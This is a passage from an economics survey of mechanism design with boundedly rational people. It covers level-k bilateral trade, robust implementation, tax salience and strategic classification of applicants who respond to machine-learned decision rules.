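| The two menu steps, with the full calculation | 58% | 50% |
| The usual steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |

Of the people who learned the usual steps of deferred acceptance, 76 per cent could work out their own result in an example at the first attempt, but the group scored hardly better on the test than people who had learned almost nothing about the mechanism. The English parents who passed a quiz on the rules may have been in the same position. The full menu calculation was harder to follow than the usual steps and seems to have obscured the simple argument it was meant to make clear.

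The short menu description improved understanding much more than it improved behaviour. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a threshold in test scores that helps to explain this. Participants who scored below about 75 to 80 per cent ranked the prizes honestly around half the time, whether their scores were low or middling. Above the threshold, most did so in 80 to 100 per cent of rounds. A slightly better explanation may therefore not change the behaviour of someone who still scores below the threshold. People given the short description must also trust that the organiser works out the menu without looking at their list, which they cannot check.

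### Giving up strict dominance for transparency

A designer could also show people more of what others have done. This often seems to help, but the mechanism is then usually no longer strategy-proof. Suppose a second-price auction lets later bidders see earlier bids. The first bidder values the object at 10, and her only rival plans to bid 9 if she bids 10 but not to bid if she bids 5. Bidding her true value earns her 1, while bidding 5 wins her the object for nothing. Few rivals would behave this way, but a dominant strategy has to be best whatever rivals do.

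In *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Nagel and Saitto (2025) propose a standard that permits more openness. First, each person must have a strategy that would be dominant if the others could not react to what they see. Second, when everyone uses such a strategy, nobody should be able to gain by changing theirs, even after learning everyone's preferences. People who do not imagine that others might react to them will therefore see their strategy as dominant. More sophisticated people still have no reason to depart from that strategy if the others use theirs.

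The standard explains why eBay shows bidders the earlier losing bids but not the amount of the highest one. An ascending auction would not suit eBay because all the bidders would have to be present at once. Suppose the site also showed the leading bid, and a bidder who values an object at 15 has bid 15. A later bidder who values it at 10 then knows that she can't win at a price worth paying. She loses nothing by bidding 14, which raises the leader's price to 14. If later bidders regularly bid one below the leader, the leader would have done better to bid 11 and pay 10. Hiding the top bid prevents this because the later bidder might still win, so she has a reason to bid her true value. Nagel and Saitto show that, among second-price auctions where people bid at different times, this format reveals as much as their standard allows.

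Step-by-step versions of deferred acceptance also meet the standard, although no stable mechanism can be obviously strategy-proof in general. Nagel and Saitto cite several experiments, including some on matching, in which more open mechanisms did better than strategy-proof ones. The theory can account for these results, but the experiments came before it and so don't show that it can predict new ones. Openness can also be a drawback, because families may not want others to see their school choices, and firms that meet repeatedly in government auctions could use the extra information to collude. Nagel and Saitto therefore recommend their standard mainly for people who deal with each other only occasionally.

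## How should a mechanism or tax be designed when people make mistakes?

Some people make mistakes even in the simplest mechanisms, and a designer can respond in two ways. One is to design the rules around a specific model of these mistakes, which may achieve better results than would be possible if people were rational. The other is to look for rules that work under many models of behaviour, though these usually achieve somewhat less. Economists have compared the two approaches most closely for a market with one buyer and one seller.

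### One buyer and one seller

Suppose a piano is worth C pounds to its owner and V pounds to a possible buyer. Each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and each person knows only their own. They should trade whenever V exceeds C. If they always did, the average gain across all pairs would be £16.70, counting the pairs that should not trade as zero.

The buyer has a reason to understate V, and the seller has a reason to overstate C. Vickrey's approach would make them honest by charging the buyer C and paying the seller V, so that neither person's report affects their own price. But somebody has to add V − C to every sale, which comes to the entire £16.70 per pair. An entry fee can't recover the money, because a buyer with a value near zero expects to gain almost nothing and would stay away.

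Suppose that the buyer's and seller's values are independent, their ranges overlap, participation is voluntary and nobody subsidises the trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism then has an equilibrium (a situation where everyone's strategy is best given the others' strategies) in which every worthwhile trade takes place. In the piano example, the most any mechanism can achieve in equilibrium is £14.10 per pair.

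A double auction achieves it. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an asking price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In equilibrium both shade their offers, and they trade only when V exceeds C by at least 25.

### Traders who think one or two steps ahead

*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium with level-k reasoning, which economists have also used to explain weak responses to forward guidance. A level-1 buyer who values the good at V expects the asking price to be a random number between 0 and 100. If she raises her bid b by £1, she gains a 1 per cent chance of a trade worth V − b, but pays 50p more in the b per cent of cases where she would have traded anyway. Her best bid therefore satisfies V − b = b/2, which gives b = 2V/3. A level-2 buyer expects a level-1 seller and chooses her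 best bid against that seller's asking price.

The table shows what happens in the double auction when both traders reason the same way. The formulas leave out buyers with very low values and sellers with very high costs.

| Traders | Buyer's bid | Seller's asking price | Gap between V and C needed for trade | Average gain per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2V/3 + 8.3 | 2C/3 + 25 | 25 | £14.10 |
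| Level 1 | 2V/3 | 2C/3 + 33.3 | 50 | £8.30 |
| Level 2 | 2V/3 + 11.1 | 2C/3 + 22.2 | 16.7 | £15.40 |

(Crawford gives the equivalent of £4.20 for level-1 traders and £15.30 for level-2 traders, but trade at every gap above 50 works out at £8.30, and trade at every gap above 16.7 at £15.40.)

A buyer values a piano at £80 and its seller values it at £60. In equilibrium the buyer bids £61.7 and the seller asks £65, so they miss a trade worth £20. Level-2 traders expect a tougher opponent than they meet, so they make more generous offers. The buyer bids £64.4, the seller asks £62.2, and they trade. Their mistaken beliefs let them do better than rational traders could under any mechanism.

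A designer could instead ask both people for their true values, let them trade if the reported gap is at least 25, and set the price that the double auction would have produced. For equilibrium traders the two mechanisms are equivalent. This is an example of the revelation principle, which holds that a designer can reproduce any equilibrium result with a mechanism that asks people for their private information and makes honesty an equilibrium. Economists rely on it to avoid searching through every possible set of rules.

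For level-k traders the two mechanisms are not equivalent. A level-1 buyer who is asked to report her value still expects a random number from the seller. Honest sellers' reports are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so her belief is now correct and honesty is her best choice. Replacing the double auction with direct reporting raises the average gain for level-1 pairs from £8.30 to £14.10, but lowers it for level-2 pairs from £15.40 to £14.10. A designer should therefore use the double auction only if the traders are very likely to be at level 2. If both traders are at the same level, the designer has to be more than 80 per cent sure that it is level 2, because the auction gains £1.30 if they are at level 2 and loses £5.80 if they are at level 1.

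When values are not spread evenly, a mechanism that makes honesty best for level-1 traders generally won't make it best for level-2 traders. Crawford shows that a designer who can't tell traders' levels apart and wants all of them to be honest can essentially only post a price, which each trader can accept or refuse. In the piano example, a price of £50 yields an average gain of £12.50, which is £1.60 less than the best equilibrium result but doesn't depend on what the traders believe about each other.

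### Why level-k reasoning relaxes so little

de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, gave the designer a stricter task. The mechanism must produce the same intended result for given values of V and C whatever the traders' levels, and the designer can't rule out either level 1 or level 2. One might expect level-k reasoning to make new results possible even so, but they proved that it does not.

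The proof starts with a level-2 buyer who has a value of 80 and believes she is facing a level-1 seller. The mechanism has to produce the intended result for that pairing too, so she expects her strategy to lead to the result intended for a buyer with a value of 80. If she acted as she would with a value of 70, she would expect the result intended for 70. Since her strategy is her best response, she must like the result for 80 at least as much. The same argument applies to every pair of values and to the seller. This is the condition that makes honesty an equilibrium for rational traders, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite impossibility applies again. The argument holds whatever people assume about level-0 behaviour, even if the designer could choose that assumption for them.

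This conclusion doesn't apply to Crawford's double auction, because its results depend on the traders' levels. Two level-2 traders with values of 80 and 60 trade, but two level-1 traders with the same values don't. De Clippel and colleagues doubt that such differences are justified, since a person's depth of reasoning doesn't affect what the piano is worth to them. Crawford replies that there are few precedents for how to treat levels of reasoning. In Kneeland's *Mechanism design with level-k types*, the designer may treat levels differently, which makes efficient trade between one buyer and one seller always possible.

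The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what a designer may aim for. The unequal treatment seems harmless if the only goal is to sell more pianos to people who want them. It would be harder to defend in school admissions, where a child could lose a place because their parents thought one step ahead instead of two.

### Choices that fit no utility function

Level-k traders misjudge each other but have stable preferences. Some people, however, make choices that fit no stable ranking. Suppose a tenant prefers a small central flat to a large distant one. When the letting agent adds another large distant flat at a higher rent, the original large flat looks like a bargain and the tenant takes it. No utility function can describe this reversal, because the small flat and the original large flat have not changed.

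de Clippel (2014), in *Behavioral Implementation*, therefore describes each person by what they would choose from every possible menu. Once everyone else has acted, a mechanism leaves a person with a menu of the results they can still bring about. To get an intended result, the designer needs menus from which everyone would choose that result. If people's choices change so that the designer would want a different result, at least one person must also choose something else from their menu. Otherwise the old result would persist.

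When people are rational, a designer can remove options that nobody picks without changing what people choose. But a tenant choosing between two flats may switch from one to the other when an overpriced third flat is taken off the list. So a designer can't safely use the revelation principle to replace a complicated mechanism with one that simply asks people for their preferences, because the simpler mechanism may offer smaller menus.

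This generality means a designer may have to consider many more patterns of choice. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, but there are 20,736 ways to choose one option from each possible menu of two, three or four. De Clippel also assumes that the participants know how the others would choose. His conditions are useful for checking whether a rule could work for people with a known bias, but few designers will know enough to build a rule from them.

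### Rules that assume less

Bergemann and Morris argue in *Robust mechanism design* that designers usually assume too much common knowledge. In the double auction, for instance, the buyer's equilibrium bid is right only if she knows how sellers' costs are distributed, knows that sellers know how buyers' values are distributed, and so on. Bergemann and Morris look for rules that work whatever people believe about each other.

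The natural test is ex post incentive compatibility, which requires that if everyone else is honest, a person would not regret being honest even after learning all the others' information. When people know their own values, as the piano traders do, this is the same as strategy-proofness. Bergemann and Morris show that a rule with one intended result for each situation can work for all possible beliefs only if it passes this test. When the designer would accept several results, including in some cases where payments have to balance, a rule can work for all beliefs without passing it. For the piano, requiring strategy-proofness and balanced payments again leads to a posted price.

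This approach allows people to have any beliefs, but it still assumes that they act optimally on those beliefs. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz 2002) drops that assumption for up to k participants, who may be "faulty" and do anything. Nobody knows who the faulty participants are, exactly how many there are, or what they will do. The mechanism must give everyone else strategies that remain optimal regardless.

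Suppose seven engineers know which of two repairs a bridge needs, and the city carries out the repair that most of them name. If two engineers are faulty and the other five are honest, the right repair wins, and no one of the five could change this by lying, since four honest votes would remain. With three faulty engineers, a single lie could tip the vote. Eliaz's general result has the same limit: the number of faulty people must be less than half the group minus one, which for seven people means at most two.

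A simple vote doesn't fully meet Eliaz's standard, because all seven engineers could name the wrong repair and no one engineer could correct the result alone. Eliaz gives conditions under which a designer can rule out such cases. The approach suits committees better than markets, because with one buyer and one seller there is no sound majority to make up for one person's mistake.

### When a rule changes what people want

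The designer may also misjudge people's motives, and the rule itself may change them. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) reports a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay. After a four-week count of late parents, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Over the next twelve weeks, the number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres abolished the fine.

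Guilt may explain this. Suppose a parent found the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting as unpleasant as losing 15 shekels. If a fine of 10 shekels made lateness feel like a service she had paid for, she would lose 10 shekels but no longer feel guilty, so being late would bother her less than before. Economists call this the crowding out of motives. If this explanation is right, a fine of 50 shekels would have reduced lateness, but the experiment tested only one small fine.

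Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation in which parents' motives don't change. Parents may not have known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and some may have feared that it would expel their child. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. They would still know this after the fine ended, just as they might still feel less guilt. The results don't show whether the fine changed what parents wanted or what they knew. Either way, a designer who used the old relation between cost and lateness would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

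*Mechanism design and intentions* (Bierbrauer and Netzer, 2016) studies people who want to be kind to those who treat them kindly. If the designer knows exactly how much each person cares about this, the mechanism can use their kindness by including selfish options that nobody is expected to take. Passing up these options looks generous and earns cooperation in return. An earlier version of the paper shows that this can overcome the Myerson–Satterthwaite impossibility.

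A designer who doesn't know how much people care about kindness can rely on an "insurance property", which means that one person's report can't make another better or worse off. Nobody can then be kind or unkind through their report, so it doesn't matter how much people care. Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, find that some standard mechanisms for trade and taxation systematically fail when people have social motives, while others work for selfish and unselfish people alike. Again, designers can exploit a departure from the standard agent if they know exactly what it is, but otherwise they have to make it irrelevant.

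### Taxes that people overlook

US shops usually show prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. For *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) persuaded a supermarket to show tax-inclusive prices for 750 products for three weeks. The tax was 7.375 per cent, and shoppers paid the same total as before. Demand fell by 8 per cent. If shoppers had already taken the tax into account, the new labels would have made no difference.

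The size of the fall indicates how much of the tax shoppers had overlooked. If demand falls by 1.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in a visible price, an 8 per cent fall corresponds to a 5 per cent rise. Shoppers had therefore behaved as if the tax was about 2.4 per cent, or a third of its real size. A new kind of label might also have put people off for other reasons, but taxes on alcohol show a similar pattern. Raising taxes included in the posted price reduced drinking more than raising taxes added at the till.

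Overlooked taxes do less damage to trade. Suppose a good costs p to supply, the tax is t dollars, and shoppers take only a fraction m of it into account. Let D be the number of sales lost for each dollar added to the price that shoppers perceive. The tax then prevents Dmt sales. The people who stop buying valued the good at between p and p + mt, so each lost sale wastes mt/2 on average:

efficiency cost = ½ × D × m² × t²

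If shoppers notice a third of the tax, its efficiency cost is a ninth of what it would be with full attention. Some people buy goods they would not have bought had they noticed the tax. This leaves them worse off, but the government receives the tax they pay.

This calculation assumes that overspending on one good doesn't distort other purchases. Someone who spends $500 more on a car than she planned may have to cut back on food when she would have preferred a cheaper car. Chetty and colleagues show that a tax can therefore cause an efficiency loss even if it leaves demand for the taxed good unchanged. They also show that, unlike in the standard model, it matters whether the government collects a tax from the seller or the buyer, because only a tax on the seller appears in the posted price.

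Farhi and Gabaix (2020), in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, work out what inattention means for the best tax rate. In a simple case, let Λ be the extra value of a dollar in the government's hands compared with a dollar in a shopper's pocket, and let q be the number of sales. A small increase in a low tax raises about q dollars for each dollar added to the rate, with a benefit of Λq. It also adds Dm²t to the efficiency cost. The best tax makes the two equal:

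t/p = Λ/(ε × m²)

where ε = Dp/q is the percentage fall in demand when a visible price rises by 1 per cent. If Λ is 0.05 and ε is 1, the best tax is 5 per cent when everyone notices it in full and 20 per cent when everyone notices half of it.

The best tax rate depends on how attention varies among shoppers as well as on its average. Suppose half of all shoppers notice the whole tax and half notice none of it. Average attention is one-half, the same as if every shopper noticed half the tax, but the average of m² is one-half instead of one-quarter. The efficiency cost therefore doubles, and the best tax falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The cost rises because an attentive shopper may leave a product on the shelf while an inattentive one who wants it less buys it.

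In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones tested how 2,998 online shoppers reacted to sales taxes. On average, shoppers reacted to ordinary taxes as if they were a quarter of their real size, though individuals differed widely. Tripling the taxes nearly doubled attention, so the perceived tax rose almost sixfold. The efficiency cost grows with the square of the perceived tax, so it rose almost 36-fold, compared with ninefold if attention had stayed constant. A government that used attention measured at today's rates to justify much higher ones would make the mistake Lucas described, of assuming that behaviour stays the same when policy changes.

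Inattention weakens taxes meant to change behaviour. If each litre of a fuel does $1 of harm to other people and each driver notices half of the tax, it takes a $2 tax to make drivers act as if they bore that cost. But if half of drivers notice the whole tax and half notice none of it, a $2 tax would discourage the attentive drivers too much and still not affect the others. The best tax is then $1, and the inattentive half still buys too much. A limit on quantities or a clearer price label may work better.

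### Which choices should count?

The tax formula treats only choices at visible prices as evidence of what people really want, whereas economists normally treat all choices as evidence. If a shopper buys shampoo when she could have kept her money, they infer that she is better off with the shampoo. But the supermarket's customers bought less when only the label changed, so some of them must have chosen differently between the same two options.

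In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a criterion that never overrules choice. Option x counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. When the person's choices conflict, the criterion doesn't rank the two.

Suppose a shopper buys shampoo if the price on the label is at most $10.50, and ignores any tax that the label leaves out. She will pay up to $10.50 in total if the label includes tax, and up to $11.27 if it doesn't. The criterion implies that she gains from buying at any total below $10.50 and loses at any total above $11.27. Between these prices, it doesn't determine whether she gains or loses. An economist can therefore put bounds on a policy's benefit to her without claiming to know how much she really values the shampoo.

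If people are easily swayed, though, the range may be too wide to guide any decision. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to exclude some choices on principled grounds. In the supermarket, there is a good case for ignoring choices made with the ordinary labels, since the shopper was wrong about a fact she could check on her receipt. Her value for the shampoo is then $10.50.

In other cases, it is less clear whether someone has made a mistake. A present-biased person who plans to save next month and then spends the money is not wrong about any fact. Whether a policymaker will want to discourage the spending depends on whether they judge the person's welfare by the earlier plan or the later choice. An applicant who leaves a desirable college off her list may have misunderstood the rules or may be avoiding disappointment, and only the misunderstanding is plainly a mistake. Farhi and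 Gabaix's theory separates the utility that guides people's decisions from the utility they experience, but someone still has to specify the experienced utility.

Critics object that this lets the planner's own opinions decide what counts as a mistake. Douglas Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* raises the related concern that methods for recovering people's "true" objectives may depend on assumptions nobody can verify. Under his own approach, the planner has to name the choices to be ignored and give a reason, which makes the planner's judgement easier to see but doesn't remove it. A planner who is unsure can calculate the best policy with and without the disputed choices. If the two policies are close, the dispute matters little in practice, but if they are far apart, more data on how people behave won't settle which is better.

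## What changes when people respond to a machine-learned decision rule?

A lender can train a statistical model on past borrowers and use it to decide who gets a loan. The model identifies features that correlated with repayment when applicants had no reason to change them. Once loans depend on those features, applicants have a reason to change them, and the correlation may break down, as the Lucas critique would suggest. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers (rules that sort people into groups, such as "approve" and "reject") when the people being classified change their features to get a better decision. In the standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the decision-maker announces a classifier and everyone responds as a rational agent.

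### A loan score with a threshold

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a credit score of at least 620. Approval is worth $1,000 to an applicant. Raising the score by one point costs $50, perhaps in fees for moving debts between accounts, and does not make the applicant any more likely to repay. An applicant with score x chooses the new score x′ that maximises

1,000 × (1 if x′ is at least 620, otherwise 0) − 50 × (distance from x to x′)

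An applicant at 610 pays $500 to reach 620 and comes out $500 ahead. One at 595 would have to pay $1,250, which is more than reaching 620 is worth to her, so she stays at 595. Nobody pays to go past 620, because extra points bring no further benefit. Everyone who starts between 600 and 620 therefore ends at exactly 620, leaving no one just below it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the pattern does not depend on these numbers. When rational people know a yes-or-no rule and larger changes cost more, either nobody responds or a spike appears at the boundary. Differences in cost between people affect who moves but not where they stop. If people are only approximately rational, some may overshoot, which spreads out the spike. But nobody makes a costly change to end up just short of the threshold, so the gap below it remains.

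The paper compares this prediction with three data sets that other researchers collected. In 2003, lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for loans at the best rates, yet American scores from that year form a smooth distribution with no gap. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers come, and restaurants can post fake reviews. Yet the unrounded ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points. In New York, scores on high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, because teachers grading the exams raised some students' scores to just above them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

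The exam data suggest that the standard model works when people know the cutoff and can set the score exactly. Teachers met both conditions, whereas students knew the cutoff but could not control their marks exactly. That limit doesn't make students irrational. The smooth distributions are therefore evidence that at least one of a known rule, exact control and a best response is missing, but they don't show which. The credit data are the weakest of the three datasets, since lenders also looked at other information and did not all use the same cutoff.

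### Why retraining may never settle

Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on new data. A classifier is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that results from its use, so retraining on that data does not change it.

Suppose scores are evenly spread around the threshold. Applicants whose original score is 600 have a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and the chance is half a percentage point higher for each additional point in the original score. The lender wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a bad loan and a rejected good borrower equally. If nobody changed their score, the best threshold would be 600.

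If everyone is rational, a threshold of 615 is stable. Applicants who started between 595 and 615 all gather at 615, and 52.5 per cent of them repay, so the lender has no reason to exclude them. Lowering the threshold a little would change nothing, because nobody is left just below it. Lowering it past 595 would let in people who mostly default. Every threshold from 610 to 620 is stable for the same reason.

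Now suppose that 10 per cent of applicants never change their scores. With a threshold of 615, the lender finds that most of the few people between 600 and 615 repay, and lowers the threshold to 600. Applicants from 580 upwards then raise their scores to 600, and slightly more than half of this group default. The lender moves the threshold just above 600 to keep them out, and they raise their scores again. This continues until the threshold reaches about 610, where the group has become good enough to accept. The lender then lowers the threshold to 600 to include the reliable people who never changed their scores, and the cycle starts again.

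Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in settings like this one no stable threshold exists if any share of people, however small, fails to respond while the rest are rational. Reducing that share does not make the cycle smaller. As the share approaches zero, the top of the cycle in the example approaches 610 and the bottom stays at 600.

### Who pays for a high threshold?

A lender who can predict how people will respond doesn't have to keep retraining until the rule stops changing. The lender can instead choose the performatively optimal classifier, which makes the fewest mistakes after people have responded to it. With rational applicants, the best threshold is 620, which admits exactly the people who started at 600 or above. The lender would have accepted the same people if nobody had changed their score, but an applicant who started at 600 now has to spend $1,000 to get the same loan.

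If half of all applicants never respond, the best threshold is 610. A lender that kept the threshold at 620 because it assumed everyone was rational would make twice as many avoidable mistakes, since it would turn away people between 600 and 620 who did not know they had to raise their scores or could not do so. Responsive applicants at 600 would also pay $1,000 when $500 would have been enough.

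The social burden of a classifier is the average effort or money that qualified people must spend to be accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare all models of behaviour in which nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth to them, and nobody who is accepted would be rejected under a lower threshold. For a single score, and under mild further conditions, they prove that assuming standard rational agents leads to the highest optimal threshold in this class, and so the greatest burden.

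They conclude that a decision-maker choosing among plausible models should not pick the one that harms others most. This moral argument can't show that the standard model is false. If applicants really are rational, a lender who assumes otherwise will approve more bad loans. The theorem is still useful to a lender who doesn't know how people will respond, because it shows that planning for the cleverest applicants, which may look cautious, harms honest and less responsive ones.

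### People who aim at the wrong threshold

To find a better model, Jagadeesan and colleagues start from conditions that the responses should meet. One condition, aggregate smoothness, requires that a small change in the rule changes the aggregate response only a little, with no spike at the decision boundary. Formally, if people have responded to rule θ and the lender judges them by rule θ′, the error rate must have a derivative with respect to θ′ that is continuous in both rules. This guarantees that a locally stable classifier exists, meaning that no slight adjustment would reduce its error rate on the data it produces. In ordinary cases the guarantee still holds when some people never respond.

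They also keep the limit on spending, so a lender has less to find out. If the lender knows that the best threshold lies between 600 and 620, only people who start between 580 and 640 could cross it, and the lender can ignore everyone else. They estimate that the number of individual responses the lender must observe is proportional to the square of the share of people in this range. If a tenth of the population is in it, the lender needs a hundredth as many responses.

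Their noisy-response model meets both conditions. Each person misperceives the rule by a random amount and then responds as a rational agent would to the rule they think they face:

perceived threshold = true threshold + noise

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true threshold is still 620. An applicant at 610 can raise her score to at most 630. If she thinks the threshold is 610 or lower, she does nothing and is rejected. If she thinks it is 615, she moves to 615 and is also rejected. If she thinks it is 625, she moves to 625 and is approved with five points more than she needed. If she thinks it is above 630, she gives up. The table gives the chance of each result.

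| Starting score | Thinks her score is enough | Moves but falls short | Moves and is approved | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 | 7% | 43% | 19% | 31% |
| 610 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% |
| 615 | 31% | 19% | 43% | 7% |

The lender would approve a standard rational agent who started at any of these points. With noise, people end up on both sides of 620, so the spike and the gap disappear. The lender has less gaming to defend against, and the best threshold in the example falls from 620 to about 606.

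The model assumes that people treat their guess as certain. A careful applicant who knew that her guess had a standard error of 10 points would calculate that each extra point raises her chance of approval by at most 4 percentage points, which is worth $40. Since a point costs $50, she would not move at all. Noisy response therefore describes people who are wrong without knowing it, and people who know they are uncertain could behave quite differently.

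The lender can estimate the noise by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, without first trying out a harmful classifier. Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much a wrong estimate can raise the rate of mistakes, though the limit is loose. For a single score, if the true standard deviation is 10.5 and the lender thinks it is 10, their formula guarantees only that the rate of mistakes will be at most 32 percentage points above the lowest possible.

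### Paying Kenyans to fool an algorithm

The best evidence on how people respond to a learned rule comes from a field experiment in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to adapt. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers built an app to record how 1,557 volunteers used their phones, and paid them based on that use.

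The researchers first recorded normal behaviour in weeks without incentives. In other weeks they paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text message sent. For each US cent of incentive, people sent about 25 more texts a week, but the number of people they called during working hours rose by only 0.5. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

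Björkegren and colleagues used these measurements to build a rule that allows for gaming. If the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, a rational person responds to a rule by shifting to

new behaviour = usual behaviour + weight in the rule ÷ cost of changing it

where "cost" is the number that sets how quickly the expense rises. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict income, say, from usual behaviour. Their method chooses the weights that best predict it from the new behaviour. It therefore puts less weight on things that are easy to change, such as texts, even if they predict income well when nobody is trying to change them.

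In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having, for example, a high income. Some also saw how the rule worked. Revealing the rule reduced accuracy by 23 per cent on average for the ordinary method, but by only about 8 per cent for the adjusted method. The rules for income were not very accurate to begin with, since a dozen measures of phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in monthly income between participants.

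According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, individual responses in this experiment were very noisy. People who saw the weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, and people who did not see them often moved in the wrong direction. The adjusted method still did better, even though it assumes that everyone responds optimally. This may be because the payments rose gradually with the app's estimate, so someone who fell a little short lost only a little money, whereas someone just short of a loan threshold would lose the whole loan. A model that assumes people optimise, with their costs estimated from experiments, may therefore predict the average response to a gradual reward quite well but do much worse with a yes-or-no decision.

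### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

Many companies hide their rules to prevent gaming, but applicants can often find out what past rules were. Universities, for instance, publish the previous year's admission cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, which amounts to adaptive expectations about a rule instead of a price. The latest classifier has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ² and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

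Hiding the classifier can provably multiply the decision-maker's mistakes, compared with revealing it to people who respond in the standard way. In some situations the factor is about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. In others it is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. The decision-maker corrects the rule after each mistake, but people with long memories keep responding to the old versions. These are worst cases from a theory in which people may also make pointless changes, so a lender cannot use them to estimate how many more mistakes secrecy would cause in practice.

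### Misjudging which features count

In models of noisy response, errors average out across people. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) consider people who all misjudge a rule in the same direction, giving too little weight to the most important feature and too much to the least important.

Suppose an employer rates applicants as 0.7 × CV + 0.3 × cover letter and interviews anyone who scores at least 55. Everyone thinks the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and improving either document by a point takes the same effort.

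- Ann has 40 for her CV and 60 for her letter. She thinks her score is 48, so she raises her CV by 11.7 points to gain the missing 7. Her true score goes from 46 to 54.2, and she is rejected after doing most of the work.
- Bob has 60 for his CV and 40 for his letter. He thinks his score is 52 and raises his CV by 5 points. His true score goes from 54 to 57.5, although an improvement of 1.5 points would have been enough.

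Such mistakes can help an employer by making gaming less effective, but Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that they can also hurt the employer. If the people like Ann are mostly well qualified and the people like Bob mostly are not, the errors keep out qualified people and let in unqualified ones. This can happen even if the employer knows about the bias and chooses the best rule given that bias.

An online study tested whether people make these mistakes by asking 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. Participants had 10 hours to divide between two or four parts of the application, and a bar chart showed how much weight an algorithm gave to each part. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

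| Parts of the application | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, with similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, with unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, with unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, participants spent too little time on the most important part, by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. The rule was fully visible, so a lack of information can't explain this. Participants may have misjudged the weights, or they may have been reluctant to leave any part untouched. With four unequally weighted parts, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important one, where every hour was wasted. When the weights were similar, the participants who misallocated their time all spent too much of it on the résumé, which had a lower starting score, and misjudged weights do not explain that.

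The groups were small, and no real college place was at stake. The mistakes may also have had little effect on scores. If the weights for two parts were 0.7 and 0.3, the best plan (8 hours and 2) would add 24 points to the total score, and an equal split would add 22.5. Those 1.5 points matter to someone close to a threshold, but hardly at all to anyone else. Even so, the errors tended to go in one direction, which a model with noise that averages to zero would not capture.

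### Simulated people

Applicants can now ask a chatbot how to improve their chances. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated applicants who followed the advice of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, with 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including loans and hiring. The chatbots had no access to the decision rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the standard model's best response did, and sometimes more. At the individual level, the advice was more varied than the best response and spread effort more evenly across features.

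No human applicants took part, so the study can't show how people respond on their own. It does suggest that the standard model could predict average behaviour better if people take such advice, but the model would still predict each person's behaviour poorly.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, cite that study as evidence that people depart from rationality, which it is not. Their own model replaces the rational agent with one based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk. It combines loss aversion with two other departures. People judge results against a rough idea of where they stand, and they distort probabilities:

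perceived chance = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.7, the value Lv and colleagues use in their main simulations, a 5 per cent chance of approval feels like 11 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance feels like 68 per cent. Some applicants therefore give up although a change would be worthwhile, and others change more than they need to. A classifier built for rational people makes two kinds of error. In what Lv and colleagues call over-defence, it rejects good applicants because its threshold is set high to guard against gaming that does not happen. In under-defence, it accepts bad applicants who changed more than rational people would.

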